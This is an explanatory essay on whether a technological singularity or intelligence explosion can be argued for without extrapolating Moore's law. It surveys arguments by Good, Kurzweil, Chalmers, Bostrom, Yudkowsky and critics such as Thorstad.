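# Can a Singularity Be Argued for Without Extrapolating Moore's Law or Accelerating Growth?

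## What the singularity claim is, and how it is argued from growth trends

The technological singularity is a hypothetical event in which machines more intelligent than people begin to drive technical progress, and progress becomes too fast for people to follow. The word comes from mathematics, where it marks a point at which a quantity becomes infinite. It has been applied to human history since the 1950s, when the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled John von Neumann speaking of technology approaching "some essential singularity", beyond which human affairs could not go on as before. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good proposed a cause, an "intelligence explosion" set off by machines able to design better machines. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge later made the word popular. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he described a point where "our models must be discarded",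 and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) distinguished three senses in which people use the word. The loose sense is ever faster technological change with unpredictable results. In the strict sense, speed and intelligence both go to infinity. The core sense, which is the useful one, is Good's process of machines designing better machines, at whatever speed. An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in machine intelligence in which each generation of AI speeds up the making of the next, and "singularity" is the older, popular name for such an explosion and its consequences. A finite-time singularity is a narrower idea, a property of an equation whose solution grows past every limit before a definite date.

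People who predict a singularity often make three separate claims at once: that AI progress will accelerate, that it will do so soon, and that it will run to infinity. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) gives a workable definition of acceleration: each step up in capability, such as the step from the language model GPT-3 to GPT-4, arrives more quickly than the one before. The paper uses "intelligence explosion" a little more loosely, so that the term also covers a case where replacing human researchers with AI makes progress much faster once, after which it holds a steady new pace. As for timing, Chalmers reads "before long" as "within centuries" and thinks the conclusion is still interesting on that timetable.

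Hardly anyone defends the idea that AI capability will become infinite. The philosopher Toby Ord studies equations in which it does so on a fixed date, but in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) he is not sure that anyone in the field expects this to happen. Researchers who use such equations expect them to stop matching reality before that date, as capability nears a physical or practical ceiling. They claim only that the equations could fit a large part of the growth in capability.

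### Growth, feedback and returns

If the computing power that 1,000 dollars can buy doubles every two years, it grows exponentially, meaning that it multiplies by the same factor in each equal stretch of time. Growth is faster than exponential when the time between doublings shrinks. How that time shrinks determines whether the quantity becomes infinite in a finite time.

| Time taken by successive doublings | Thousandfold growth after | Millionfold growth after | Infinite after |
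|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years, every time | 20 years | 40 years | never |
| 2 years, 1 year, 8 months, 6 months, and so on (2 years divided by 1, 2, 3, 4 …) | 5.9 years | 7.2 years | never |
| 2 years, 1 year, 6 months, 3 months, and so on (half as long each time) | just under 4 years | just under 4 years | 4 years |

The bottom row is an old singularity argument. Chalmers quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's 1996 version, in which computing speed doubles for every two years of work that the designers experience. Once the designers are computer programs, each doubling of speed halves the calendar time to the next one. Chalmers calls this a "speed explosion" and points out that it is logically independent of an intelligence explosion, since machines could get faster without getting cleverer, or cleverer without getting faster.

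The doublings in that example get closer together because of a feedback loop, a process whose output returns as its input. If 100 copies of an AI research program take a year to make the program twice as efficient, the same chips can then run 200 copies. If the next doubling also takes 100 copy-years of work, the 200 copies finish it in six months.

Diminishing returns counteract this speed-up. If the easy ideas are gone and the next doubling takes 150 copy-years, the 200 copies need nine months, so progress still speeds up. If it takes 300 copy-years, they need eighteen months, and progress slows even though the workforce has doubled. In general, according to Davidson and his co-authors, progress accelerates if doubling the inputs to the loop more than doubles its output.

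In economics, an elasticity is the percentage change in an output caused by a 1 per cent change in an input. If 1 per cent more researchers raise the pace of progress by only 0.6 per cent, perhaps because some duplicate one another's work, the elasticity is 0.6. At that elasticity, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by about 52 per cent.

### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

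The best-known argument from growth comes from the inventor Ray Kurzweil, and it is more careful than the mere extension of Moore's law it is reputed to be. (Gordon Moore of Intel observed in the 1970s that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling about every two years.) *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) argues that an evolutionary process uses the methods it has already produced to make the next ones, so its rate of progress grows exponentially. As the process becomes more cost-effective, people put more resources into it, and the growth rate itself starts to grow. Kurzweil sees technology as a continuation of biological evolution by other means, so he applies the same law to both.

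Progress in any one method follows an S-curve, slow at first, then steep, then flat. Kurzweil claims that a new method takes over each time, so the chain of S-curves adds up to continuing exponential growth. His evidence is a plot of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century, rated by calculations per second per $1,000. Integrated circuits, the subject of Moore's law, are the fifth technology on that plot, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors. The doubling time shortens from three years between 1910 and 1950 to two years between 1950 and 1966 and about one year by 2001. Kurzweil's argument already accounts for the common objection that Moore's law must end, since he expected it to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over.

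Kurzweil derives dates from the curve. He estimates that the human brain has 100 billion neurons, each with 1,000 connections that perform 200 calculations per second, for a total of 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. On the curve, 1,000 dollars buys that capacity around 2023 and the capacity of all human brains together around 2049. Kurzweil adds that even a large error in the brain estimate moves the dates by only a few years. This is true if the curve holds, because at one doubling a year, a hundredfold error moves the dates by less than seven years.

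Kurzweil also offers a small mathematical model. In it, computing power per dollar is proportional to knowledge of how to build computers, and knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to computing power. This feedback loop produces plain exponential growth, "a regular Moore's Law". To make the growth rate rise, Kurzweil has to add that spending on computers also grows exponentially, which he takes from the historical record rather than deriving it from the model. The acceleration therefore depends on this second trend, and if spending levels off, growth in the model returns to an ordinary exponential. The dates come from a formula that Kurzweil fitted to twentieth-century machines, not from the feedback loop.

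He also says that hardware is "necessary but not sufficient". Human-level capability also needs the right software, which he expected engineers to obtain mainly by scanning the brain and copying its design. After that, he thinks, machines would pass people quickly because they can share what they learn, run faster and remember perfectly, which are advantages that don't depend on a growth curve.

### The hardware argument

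Several other writers reached similar conclusions by a shorter route. Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, attribute it to Vinge, the roboticist Hans Moravec and the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff. A post about the same work, Sandberg's *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), sets it out with sample dates:

1. Moore's law will lead to cheap processors of human-level power by, say, 2040.
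2. Within 30 years of having such processors, researchers will build AI that matches people.
3. Once AI matches people, an intelligence explosion will follow.
4. So there will be an intelligence explosion by 2070.

In *Power and Presence*, Moravec (1998) compared the retina with computer-vision programs that do a similar job and estimated its computing power at 1,000 million instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times larger, which gave him about 100 trillion instructions per second for the whole brain. In a companion paper, *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, he expected cheap machines of that power in the 2020s. Twenty years earlier, in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), he had estimated that electronics was a factor of a million behind the brain, thought that engineers could close the gap in ten years, and suggested human equivalence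 "perhaps by the next decade".

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, guessed that hardware with the power of one brain cost ten million dollars. At that price, 10,000 such machines, roughly a match for the world's computer scientists, would cost 100 billion dollars. If the price of computing halved every four years, the total would fall to 100 million dollars in forty years. From then on the machines would speed up computer science, and with ten million dollars invested each year, his equations reached infinity in about eleven more years. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations fail near that point, and concluded only that the growth factor would be at least 100. He also acknowledged that, where falling prices depended on technologies nobody had yet discovered, "we only have a faith based on performance of the past".

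Critics usually attack the step from cheap chips to human-level AI, because faster hardware does not supply the software a mind would need. In 2010, Chalmers thought that software was the biggest bottleneck and that hardware extrapolation was therefore "not a good guide." Sandberg partly agreed, noting that hardware had improved a billionfold since 1970 and the number of computer scientists had grown twentyfold, without an equally radical improvement in machine intelligence. The large language models built since then have made the link between computing power and AI progress look stronger. Davidson and colleagues estimate that each advance as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 has taken about 1,000 times more effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. But that measure includes software progress, so the estimate does not show that better chips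 alone are enough.

Shulman and Sandberg also concluded that the hardware trend affects how suddenly an intelligence explosion would unfold, as well as when. If human-level AI arrives as soon as the hardware allows, the first system will strain the largest computers, so few copies can run and the explosion will start slowly. If the software takes decades longer, the explosion will come later but be more sudden, because chips will have kept improving and whoever finds the missing idea can run a great many copies at once.

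### Why look for an argument without the curve

A growth trend shows what happened, but not necessarily why. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues that the hypothesis rests on "undersupported growth assumptions". One of his targets is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that roughly constant design effort has doubled the capacity of computers every 18 months, so more intelligent designers would double it faster. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper, Thorstad answers that design effort was rising all along. If each doubling took more effort than the last, the industry kept a steady pace only by working harder, and a self-improving machine would face the same rising difficulty. Solomonoff's equations include the assumption that Thorstad rejects, since they give a research community of constant size one doubling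 every four years forever.

Exponential growth does not lead to an explosion, however long it continues. An exponential curve has no particular point where it turns steep. Where it seems to bend upward on a graph depends on the scale of the axes, and the bend shifts later when the graph is redrawn to cover later years. Kurzweil, who describes the singularity as the "nearly vertical phase" of exponential growth, concedes that mathematically there is no rupture and that growth rates stay finite. Exponential growth in inputs may not even make AI progress accelerate. If each GPT-sized jump takes 1,000 times more effective compute, and effective compute grows tenfold a year, then a jump comes every three years, indefinitely. For the intervals to keep getting shorter, effective compute would have to grow faster than exponentially.

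Extending the curve also conflicts with believing in an intelligence explosion, as Yudkowsky argued in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007). Human engineers produced the historical curve. If machines cleverer than those engineers take over, progress should outpace the curve, so anyone who extends Moore's law past that moment to predict the year 2099 is assuming that no intelligence explosion takes place. At most, then, the trend can help estimate when the process might begin. In the hardware argument, it supports only the claim about cheap processors. Without the curve, the argument can no longer give a date, but this does not affect whether human-level AI would lead to an explosion, which is a question about causes.

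Growth trends also change. The research group Epoch AI tracks how much computing power the world adds each quarter in new AI chips. In October 2026, Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* estimated that these additions had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, when the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 set off a surge of buying. Over five years, sixfold annual growth would multiply the quarterly additions by almost 7,800, and 2.5-fold growth by just under 100. A forecaster who extrapolated the 2023 rate for five years would therefore overshoot by a factor of about 80 if additions grew 2.5-fold a year instead. There are signs of further slowing, but Epoch AI notes that they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips.

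The choice of measure matters as well as the choice of years. Luke Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, reports that the total stock of AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Jason Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, finds that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. All of these rates are very fast, and none shows AI progress slowing down. But they differ, so anyone extrapolating from them has to choose which trend to extend.

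### A test for dependence on trends

An argument uses a *trend as premise* if it assumes that a past growth curve will continue. We can test how much an argument depends on past growth by asking what would remain of it if the curve went flat tomorrow. Kurzweil's law and the hardware argument both use a trend as premise. Without falling prices, neither supports a predicted date, and Kurzweil's law no longer supports a prediction of acceleration either.

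Other arguments use *past data as parameter*. They start from a causal model, such as AI research programs improving their own efficiency, and take a single number from history, such as how quickly ideas get harder to find. They don't require a historical curve to continue, but they still involve a milder kind of extrapolation, because the number must be right and stay roughly right under conditions nobody has yet observed. Solomonoff's paper combines this approach with trend extrapolation. His equations for the machine era describe a causal process whose speed he sets from the historical halving of prices, while the forty-year wait before they apply is based purely on trend extrapolation.

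An argument for a singularity can also be made without Moore's law or accelerating growth. Good's is the standard example. He argues that a machine better than people at design could design a machine better than itself, and this inference would be just as strong or weak if computers had never become cheaper.

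## The argument from machines that design better machines

Good's argument is only a few sentences long. In an early version, Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, wrote that people could put a good enough machine to work on designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would then "clearly occur". The famous version came six years later. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, said that the first such machine would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. With the steps that Good skipped filled in, the argument runs as follows:

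1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. If people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, it could therefore design a machine better than itself.
5. The same is true of each machine that follows, and the improvements add up to something vast.
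6. So the first ultraintelligent machine would lead to an intelligence explosion.

The first four steps are hard to dispute, as long as surpassing people at design means producing better designs and not just the same designs sooner. The first machine is at most as good as the best that people can design, and by definition it can design a better one. Good applies the word "unquestionably" to the conclusion, which depends on step 5, but he gives no reason for step 5. The second machine might be more intelligent than the first without being a better designer, or each improvement might be smaller than the last. In the abstract of the 1965 paper, Good claims only that the machine "could design even better machines", which is step 3.

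In his 2012 reply to commentaries on his paper, Chalmers retells a parody by a teacher who heard him speak at Berkeley. It shows how much the argument depends on step 5. A superteacher is someone who surpasses every existing teacher at every kind of teaching. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and there would "unquestionably" be a teaching explosion. Chalmers doubts that anyone knows how to train a superteacher. He also doubts that a teacher who is 10 per cent better produces pupils who are 10 per cent better at teaching, especially as pupils near the limits of what a brain can hold. Machines don't have brains of a fixed size, but their gains might still shrink for other reasons.

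### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers rebuilt the argument in 2010 so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. There are three premises:

1. *Equivalence:* there will be AI.
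2. *Extension:* if there is AI, there will soon be AI+.
3. *Amplification:* if there is AI+, there will soon be AI++.

"Soon" means within decades, and each premise holds only "absent defeaters", a phrase explained below.

Chalmers supports the first premise mainly with brain emulation, which means simulating a brain closely enough to reproduce its owner's behaviour. He argues that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to emulate it, and that the result would be AI. He adds an argument from evolution, which produced human intelligence without foresight, though by 2012 he gave this argument a secondary role. Some philosophers object that a simulated brain would not really think. Chalmers answers that he measures intelligence by behaviour, and that a machine with superintelligent behaviour would transform the world whether or not it had a mind. Others think the brain uses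 physical processes that no ordinary computer can reproduce. He replies that engineers could build a machine that uses them too.

The second premise depends on how people make the first AI. They need what Chalmers calls an *extendible method*, one that they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction isn't extendible, since people can't have more intelligent children by getting better at reproducing. Brain emulation isn't obviously extendible either, because a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. This is a difficulty for his argument, since emulation is also his main reason for believing the first premise. He suggests that emulated researchers running on fast hardware could help to find an extendible method. He thinks direct programming, machine learning and artificial evolution would all qualify.

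Chalmers draws a little on history to support the second premise. He points out that new computer products soon make old ones obsolete, and expects the same of AI. But the premise requires only a modest improvement on human-level AI, so it doesn't depend on any particular growth curve continuing. The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that no method can be extended without limit. Chalmers replied that a small extension is enough, because later systems would come up with new methods. Another AI researcher, Toby Walsh, objected that being good at a task is different from being able to get better at it. Roman Yampolskiy quotes this objection in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), a response to Walsh. The objection does little to weaken the second premise, because the people who built the AI can improve it, but it matters a great deal for the third.

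The third premise makes Good's step 5 precise. Chalmers calls the difference in intelligence between the first AI+ and its designer δ (delta), and supposes that each system can create a successor more intelligent than itself by at least δ. To ensure that the steps add up to superintelligence, he suggests treating δ as a ratio, such as 1.1, and superintelligence as a fixed multiple of human intelligence, such as 100. The conclusion then follows by mathematical induction if one substantive claim, the *proportionality thesis*, is true. It holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

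A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Some defeaters are situational, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of resources. Others are motivational. People might ban the work, or an AI+ might decide that creating a more capable successor was against its interests. Chalmers thinks motivational defeaters are the most likely reason a singularity would not happen.

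The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, who heard Chalmers present the argument in New York, complained that the clause about defeaters reduces the argument to the claim that something will happen unless something prevents it. Chalmers's published definition of a defeater is narrower. For example, if each generation of AI improves less than the last, that makes the third premise false rather than counting as a defeater. Resource limits are harder to classify, and Chalmers admits that they could count either as a defeater or as a sign that the capacity was never there. A critic who expects a shortage of chips or energy to end the process could therefore accept Chalmers's argument and still not expect a singularity.

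### Steady gains and shrinking gains

The table shows three possible patterns of improvement for a system that starts at 1, the human level. The first and third are Chalmers's examples.

| Gain in each generation | Level after 10 generations | Level after 50 generations | Generations needed to reach 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% every time | 2.6 | 117 | 49 |
| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5%, and so on (10% divided by 1, 2, 3, 4 …) | 1.33 | 1.56 | about 6 × 10¹⁹ |
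| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, and so on (half the last gain) | 1.21 | 1.21 | never |

If each gain is half the last, the system can improve forever without getting more than about 21 per cent above its starting point. Walsh makes the same point in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) with a system whose intelligence never more than doubles. The system in the middle row has no ceiling, but its first doubling takes more than 600 generations. So the argument has to show both that machines could keep improving without limit and that the gains would stay large.

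McDermott called Chalmers's argument unsound because a series of shrinking gains can converge on a limit. Chalmers answered that the argument rules this out by definition, since every gain must be at least δ. That makes the argument valid, but one can still doubt the proportionality thesis, which has to guarantee that gains of that size are available.

The thesis only has to hold for a limited number of generations. If each generation improves on the last by 10 per cent, 49 are enough for a hundredfold increase, and Chalmers allows the thesis to hold for only one type of system and only over a limited range. How long this would take is a separate question, since 49 generations take about half a century at one a year but about four years at one a month. To argue that the generations would come quickly, Chalmers assumes that AI+ will run on hardware much faster than the brain, but that hardware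 doesn't have to keep getting faster.

Chalmers suspects that the gains might grow rather than just stay large, because a 10 per cent improvement in intellectual ability could lead to all sorts of breakthroughs. For example, he says that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was fairly small, but that it was enough to produce a computer rather than nothing of importance.

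Thorstad objects that this example comes from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that large gains continue through many rounds of improvement. Thorstad also objects that it treats intelligence and design ability as the same thing. Many of Turing's contemporaries were presumably more intelligent than Turing but could not have designed a computer, and the machines Turing designed had no obvious design ability of their own. It also isn't clear that the gap between Turing and an average person was small.

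These criticisms are sound, and Chalmers offers no further evidence in his 2012 reply. He concedes that he has no knockdown argument and that the prospects for a singularity may depend largely on the proportionality thesis. He was disappointed that none of the commentators had concentrated on this thesis, though at least one had touched on it. In *Introduction*, the symposium's opening article, Awret (2012) reports the AI researcher Igor Aleksander's view that greater intelligence may bring diminishing returns in design ability.

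### What "intelligence" means in the argument

Pigliucci's main complaint was that Chalmers had not defined AI, AI+ or AI++. People disagree about how to define intelligence, and measuring it is even harder. Without a measure, nobody can say when a machine has moved from one level to the next. The published paper defines the three terms, as given above, but only by comparison with people and mice. It assumes that some measure of intelligence exists without supplying one.

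Chalmers also offers a version of the argument that doesn't mention intelligence. It needs a capacity, G, that amplifies itself, so that systems with more of it can create systems with proportionately more of it again. It also needs a second capacity, H, that people care about and that rises when G rises far enough. G might be programming skill, and H some kind of scientific reasoning. If people can build a system with more G than they have, both capacities will explode. Pigliucci objected that G and its connection to other abilities were just as unspecified.

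This reply deals with half of the complaint. The argument does not need a single quantity called intelligence, and critics who think there is no such thing can substitute programming ability. But it still needs a measurable quantity, and Chalmers points out that the argument can succeed on one scale and fail on another. A system whose ability doubles with each generation, from 1 to 2 to 4 to 8, rises by a fixed amount each time on a logarithmic scale. Whether that is an explosion or steady progress depends on which scale matches what people care about. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, also calls for a more careful account of intelligence and for separating an explosion of intelligence from one of mere speed, though he is among the commentators who expect a singularity.

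Later work mostly avoids the problem by using measurable quantities, such as *algorithmic efficiency*, the inverse of the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI performance.

### Bostrom's equation

Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* puts the question of shrinking gains into an equation. *Superintelligence 6*, a guide to the relevant chapter, gives it in this form:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

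*Optimization power* is the effort going into improving a system, and *recalcitrance* is how hard it is to make the system more intelligent. An AI that works on its own design adds to the optimization power as it improves. How its intelligence then grows depends on the recalcitrance. Suppose the system does all the work itself and its optimization power equals its intelligence, I.

- If recalcitrance stays constant, the growth rate is proportional to I, and intelligence grows exponentially.
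- If recalcitrance falls in proportion to 1/I, the growth rate is proportional to I², and the equation has a finite-time singularity.
- If recalcitrance rises in proportion to I, it cancels out the extra effort, and intelligence grows by the same amount each year. Each doubling then takes twice as long as the one before.

Bostrom's example assumes falling recalcitrance. According to Thorstad, intelligence in this model doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. These figures follow if outside developers keep up a steady effort and the system's own contribution starts equal to theirs. Bostrom justifies the falling recalcitrance with the claim about constant design effort and Moore's law that Thorstad disputes. The fast version of the argument therefore takes a parameter from past data, and that parameter is wrong. Economists estimate that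 the research effort needed to keep Moore's law going rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014.

Bostrom has other reasons for expecting low recalcitrance. For instance, engineers could quickly tidy up the first brain emulation, give an AI far more to read, or run it on more hardware. Thorstad finds these scenarios plausible but sees no reason to think they would sustain growth for long, and notes that Bostrom expects improvements to emulations to reach diminishing returns. A commenter in the online discussion of *Superintelligence 6* similarly argued that gains from spare hardware and unread text are one-off events, so the case for a fast explosion must depend on a huge increase in optimization power.

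*Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2015) tries to refute Bostrom's argument by focusing on recalcitrance. Benthall says Bostrom does not consider that recalcitrance might rise with intelligence, as it would if a system made the easy discoveries first. In Benthall's version, both optimization power and recalcitrance rise linearly with intelligence, and growth settles to a constant amount per year, as in the third case above. This is a useful correction because it shows that the equation alone does not predict an explosion, but it doesn't show that recalcitrance actually rises that fast.

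Benthall argues that a system can't get very far by modifying itself alone. He looks at prediction, a skill that any intelligent system needs, and models the system as a Bayesian agent, which starts with some beliefs and revises them by the rules of probability as data come in. He considers four ways such an agent might predict better. It can calculate more accurately, until its calculations are perfect. It can calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware. It can't improve its starting beliefs in any intelligent way, because they are by definition whatever it believed before it learned anything. Finally, it can get better data, which has no known limit but requires dealing with the outside world.

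The limits are real, but Benthall doesn't say how far away they are, and a system could improve greatly before its calculations became perfect. His conclusion also applies only to a system that works in isolation. Good's machines design successors, which could run on better chips and learn from new experiments. Benthall replies that better hardware and new data may become harder to find, though he accepts that his argument against an explosion is not decisive.

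### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad is willing to grant that intelligence is a coherent concept and that machines may come close to human level. He disputes the growth that is supposed to follow.

He argues first that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty drugs that US regulators approved. By the 2000s it led to less than one. The eighteenfold rise in effort behind Moore's law is another example. Replacing human researchers with AI would not solve this, he says, because the difficulty lies in the problems themselves. Defenders of the singularity mostly agree that good ideas become harder to find. Yampolskiy, answering Walsh in *The Singularity May Be Near*, expects the easy gains to run out quickly and later improvements to be rarer and less significant.

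But rising difficulty doesn't settle the question, as the figure for Moore's law shows. Chips went through about 21 doublings between 1971 and 2014, so an eighteenfold rise in research effort means that each doubling took roughly 14 per cent more effort than the one before. If each doubling had also doubled the research effort available, it would have taken only 57 per cent as long as the last. Doubling the transistors on a chip doesn't double the number of chip designers, but an improvement in AI might increase the effort available for AI research in a similar way, because the researchers would be AI systems. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models both effects mathematically. In the model, one term represents ideas getting harder to find, others represent the growth in research capacity, and an explosion occurs if and only if the overall returns exceed 1.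 Thorstad's first objection is therefore a reason to measure the returns, as later studies try to do, rather than assume they are low.

The objection from bottlenecks is harder to answer. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the remaining tenth, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Thorstad thinks AI research has many parts that can't be sped up, especially where it needs new hardware, since mines, power stations and chip factories take years to build. A tenfold speedup would still be dramatic, but research would not keep accelerating after it.

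Whether a bottleneck stops the acceleration depends on whether it shrinks. If the tenth of the work that can't be sped up shrinks to a hundredth, the maximum speed-up rises from tenfold to a hundredfold. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, the slower of two rates limits how fast research capacity grows: the growth of effective compute and the decline in the share of tasks that only people can do. Philosophical argument can't establish how fast that share would shrink. The point about factories also has no good general answer, except to look for an explosion that needs only better software.

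Thorstad's third objection is that physical limits end growth. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, circuits overheat if they draw too much power, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. Chalmers accepts that physics sets a ceiling, but sees little reason to think that human intelligence is near it, since it would be surprising if evolution had just happened to reach the limit. In his 2012 reply, he adds that machines could go far beyond people even if human thinking were close to the best possible. He imagines a system that does in one second what hundreds of geniuses did in five years on the Manhattan Project. This is a good answer to the claim that the ceiling is low, but a weaker one to the claim that shortages will slow progress long before the ceiling. Chalmers himself remarks that most feedback loops in nature run out of resources.

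The fourth objection is that intelligence grows more slowly than the resources put into it. Thorstad cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In all five, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

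This is partly the problem of scales again. Chess and Go ratings use the Elo system, in which every extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against a given opponent by ten. A linear rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of winning. This makes "merely linear" hard to interpret, though it doesn't show that ratings understate intelligence. The case for a singularity depends on how much more research better or more numerous AI systems would get done.

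*Rebooting the singularity*, Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson's reply to Thorstad and other sceptics, assumes by default that the number of AI researchers grows in proportion to effective compute. In an online discussion of the paper, a critic objected that AI models need exponentially more computing power for linear gains in accuracy, and that running two copies of a model isn't like hiring two people with different ideas and training. Kirk-Giannini answered that the copies would work on many tasks in parallel instead of trying to do one task more accurately. He compared copying a talented engineer, whom he called Ava, with hiring more engineers from a limited pool, where each new recruit is likely to be less able than the last. The critic accepted that a few extra Avas would be worth having, but predicted that a company staffed entirely by Avas would share all of Ava's blind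 spots. The exchange ended without settling the factual question of how much many copies of one system can achieve together.

Thorstad's remaining objection is that the singularity is an extraordinary claim with little support. Growth would have to stay very fast while intelligence rose by several orders of magnitude, and real feedback loops often fade sooner. In 1960, for example, researchers fitted a curve to world population growth, and the curve reached infinity in 2026. Demographers now expect the population to level off at around 11 billion. Thorstad called the growth assumptions "implausible" in a 2022 draft of the paper and "undersupported" in the published version. The later word fits his arguments better, because they show that defenders have not made their case but do not show that growth will be slow.

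*Rebooting the singularity* responds partly by defending a weaker version of the hypothesis, which it argues has much better support than the strong version and is nearly as worrying for AI safety. For the strong version, it turns to evidence about progress in machine learning, which amounts to conceding that philosophy alone can't establish it. The original argument has no good reply to Thorstad's demand for support, because its only evidence for the proportionality thesis was the Turing example, which fails.

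The argument establishes without any data that if people build a machine that is better than they are at designing AI, it can make at least one further improvement, and a few dozen more of similar size would lead to superintelligence. The argument leaves open how large those later improvements would be. That depends on how much each gain in AI adds to the research that produces the next one, compared with how much harder the next one is to find.

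## Evidence from evolution, brains and the nature of software

For Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the key question is how much extra thinking a system gets back when it invests its thinking in more hardware, faster hardware or better algorithms for itself. Yudkowsky calls this the *return on cognitive reinvestment* and illustrates it with the first nuclear reactor, in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron there led, on average, to 1.0006 new ones, a number physicists call k. Because k was above 1, the neutron count kept growing, doubling every two minutes. It took that long only because 0.6 per cent of the neutrons emerged late, from the decay of fission products. Without the delay, the same k would have doubled the count every tenth of a second.

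The speed of a feedback loop depends on the size of the return, k, and on the generation time, which is how long one cycle takes. An AI that rewrites its own code might reinvest its gains within hours, while one that needs a new chip factory has to wait years. Self-improvement dies out if k is below 1, and AI progress resembles the steady growth of the world economy if k is slightly above 1. Yudkowsky expects k to be well above 1 and the generation time to be short.

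His main evidence for this comes from evolution, the one process known to have produced human intelligence. He doesn't rely on Moore's law, which he had argued in 2007 reflects only the pace of human engineers. He also thinks software matters more than chips. In computer chess, for example, a modern program on a ten-year-old machine plays better than a ten-year-old program on a modern machine.

### The inference from hominids

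Hominids are the group that includes modern humans and their extinct relatives. Yudkowsky's reasoning runs roughly like this:

1. Natural selection built the human brain from random mutations, without foresight, and its methods hardly changed over the course of mammalian evolution.
2. Later gains in intelligence did not take far longer than earlier ones. The step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* took about 3.2 million years, and the step from there to *Homo sapiens* about 1.8 million.
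3. The gains did not need enormously more hardware either, since a human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's.
4. So, over this range, intelligence did not become sharply harder to improve.
5. Natural selection did not get any better at designing brains as the brains improved. A self-improving AI would, so it would climb a similar curve faster and faster.
6. An AI that is good enough to make significant improvements to itself would therefore take off, while a weaker one would get stuck.

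Brain size provides some support for the fourth step. The brain uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same thinking with 19 per cent. If extra thinking were worth little, selection would keep the saving and the brain would shrink. Hominid brains grew instead, so better "algorithms" must have made extra brain tissue more valuable. This argument applies only to the period when brains were growing. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern people, and Yudkowsky accepts that the benefits of size may have levelled off recently.

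The fossil dates are weaker evidence than they look, because they don't show how much intelligence each step added, and selection for intelligence probably intensified once hominids began to compete mainly by their wits. Each gain might then have needed more selection even though it took less time. Yudkowsky replies with a result from population genetics. A mutation that raises fitness by a fraction s has a chance of about 2s of spreading through a population of N individuals, and takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations to do so. In a population of 500,000, a mutation with a 3 per cent advantage has a 6 per cent chance of spreading and needs 875 generations. With an advantage of 0.03 per cent, it has a 0.06 per cent chance and needs 87,500 generations, or more than two million years. Brains could not have changed as much as they did if each improvement had given so small an advantage.

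This is a good reply, but it sets a minimum on how much each mutation helped reproduction, not on how much it improved thinking. If hominids preferred the cleverest mates, a tiny gain in intelligence could have led to many more offspring. Yudkowsky concedes the point, though he thinks finding diminishing returns in the record requires a strained reading.

Luck could also distort the evidence, because people can only find themselves on a planet where intelligence evolved, however unlikely that was. Yudkowsky compares this to a crowd of lockpickers who each have five hours to open five locks, when each lock takes far longer than that on average. The few who succeed will have spent about the same time on every lock, including the hardest, so you can't tell from their times which locks were hard. But steps this improbable should be spread roughly evenly through the history of life, and the few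 million years between *Australopithecus* and modern humans are too short to contain one. Even the fifty million years or so since our mouse-like ancestors are probably too short.

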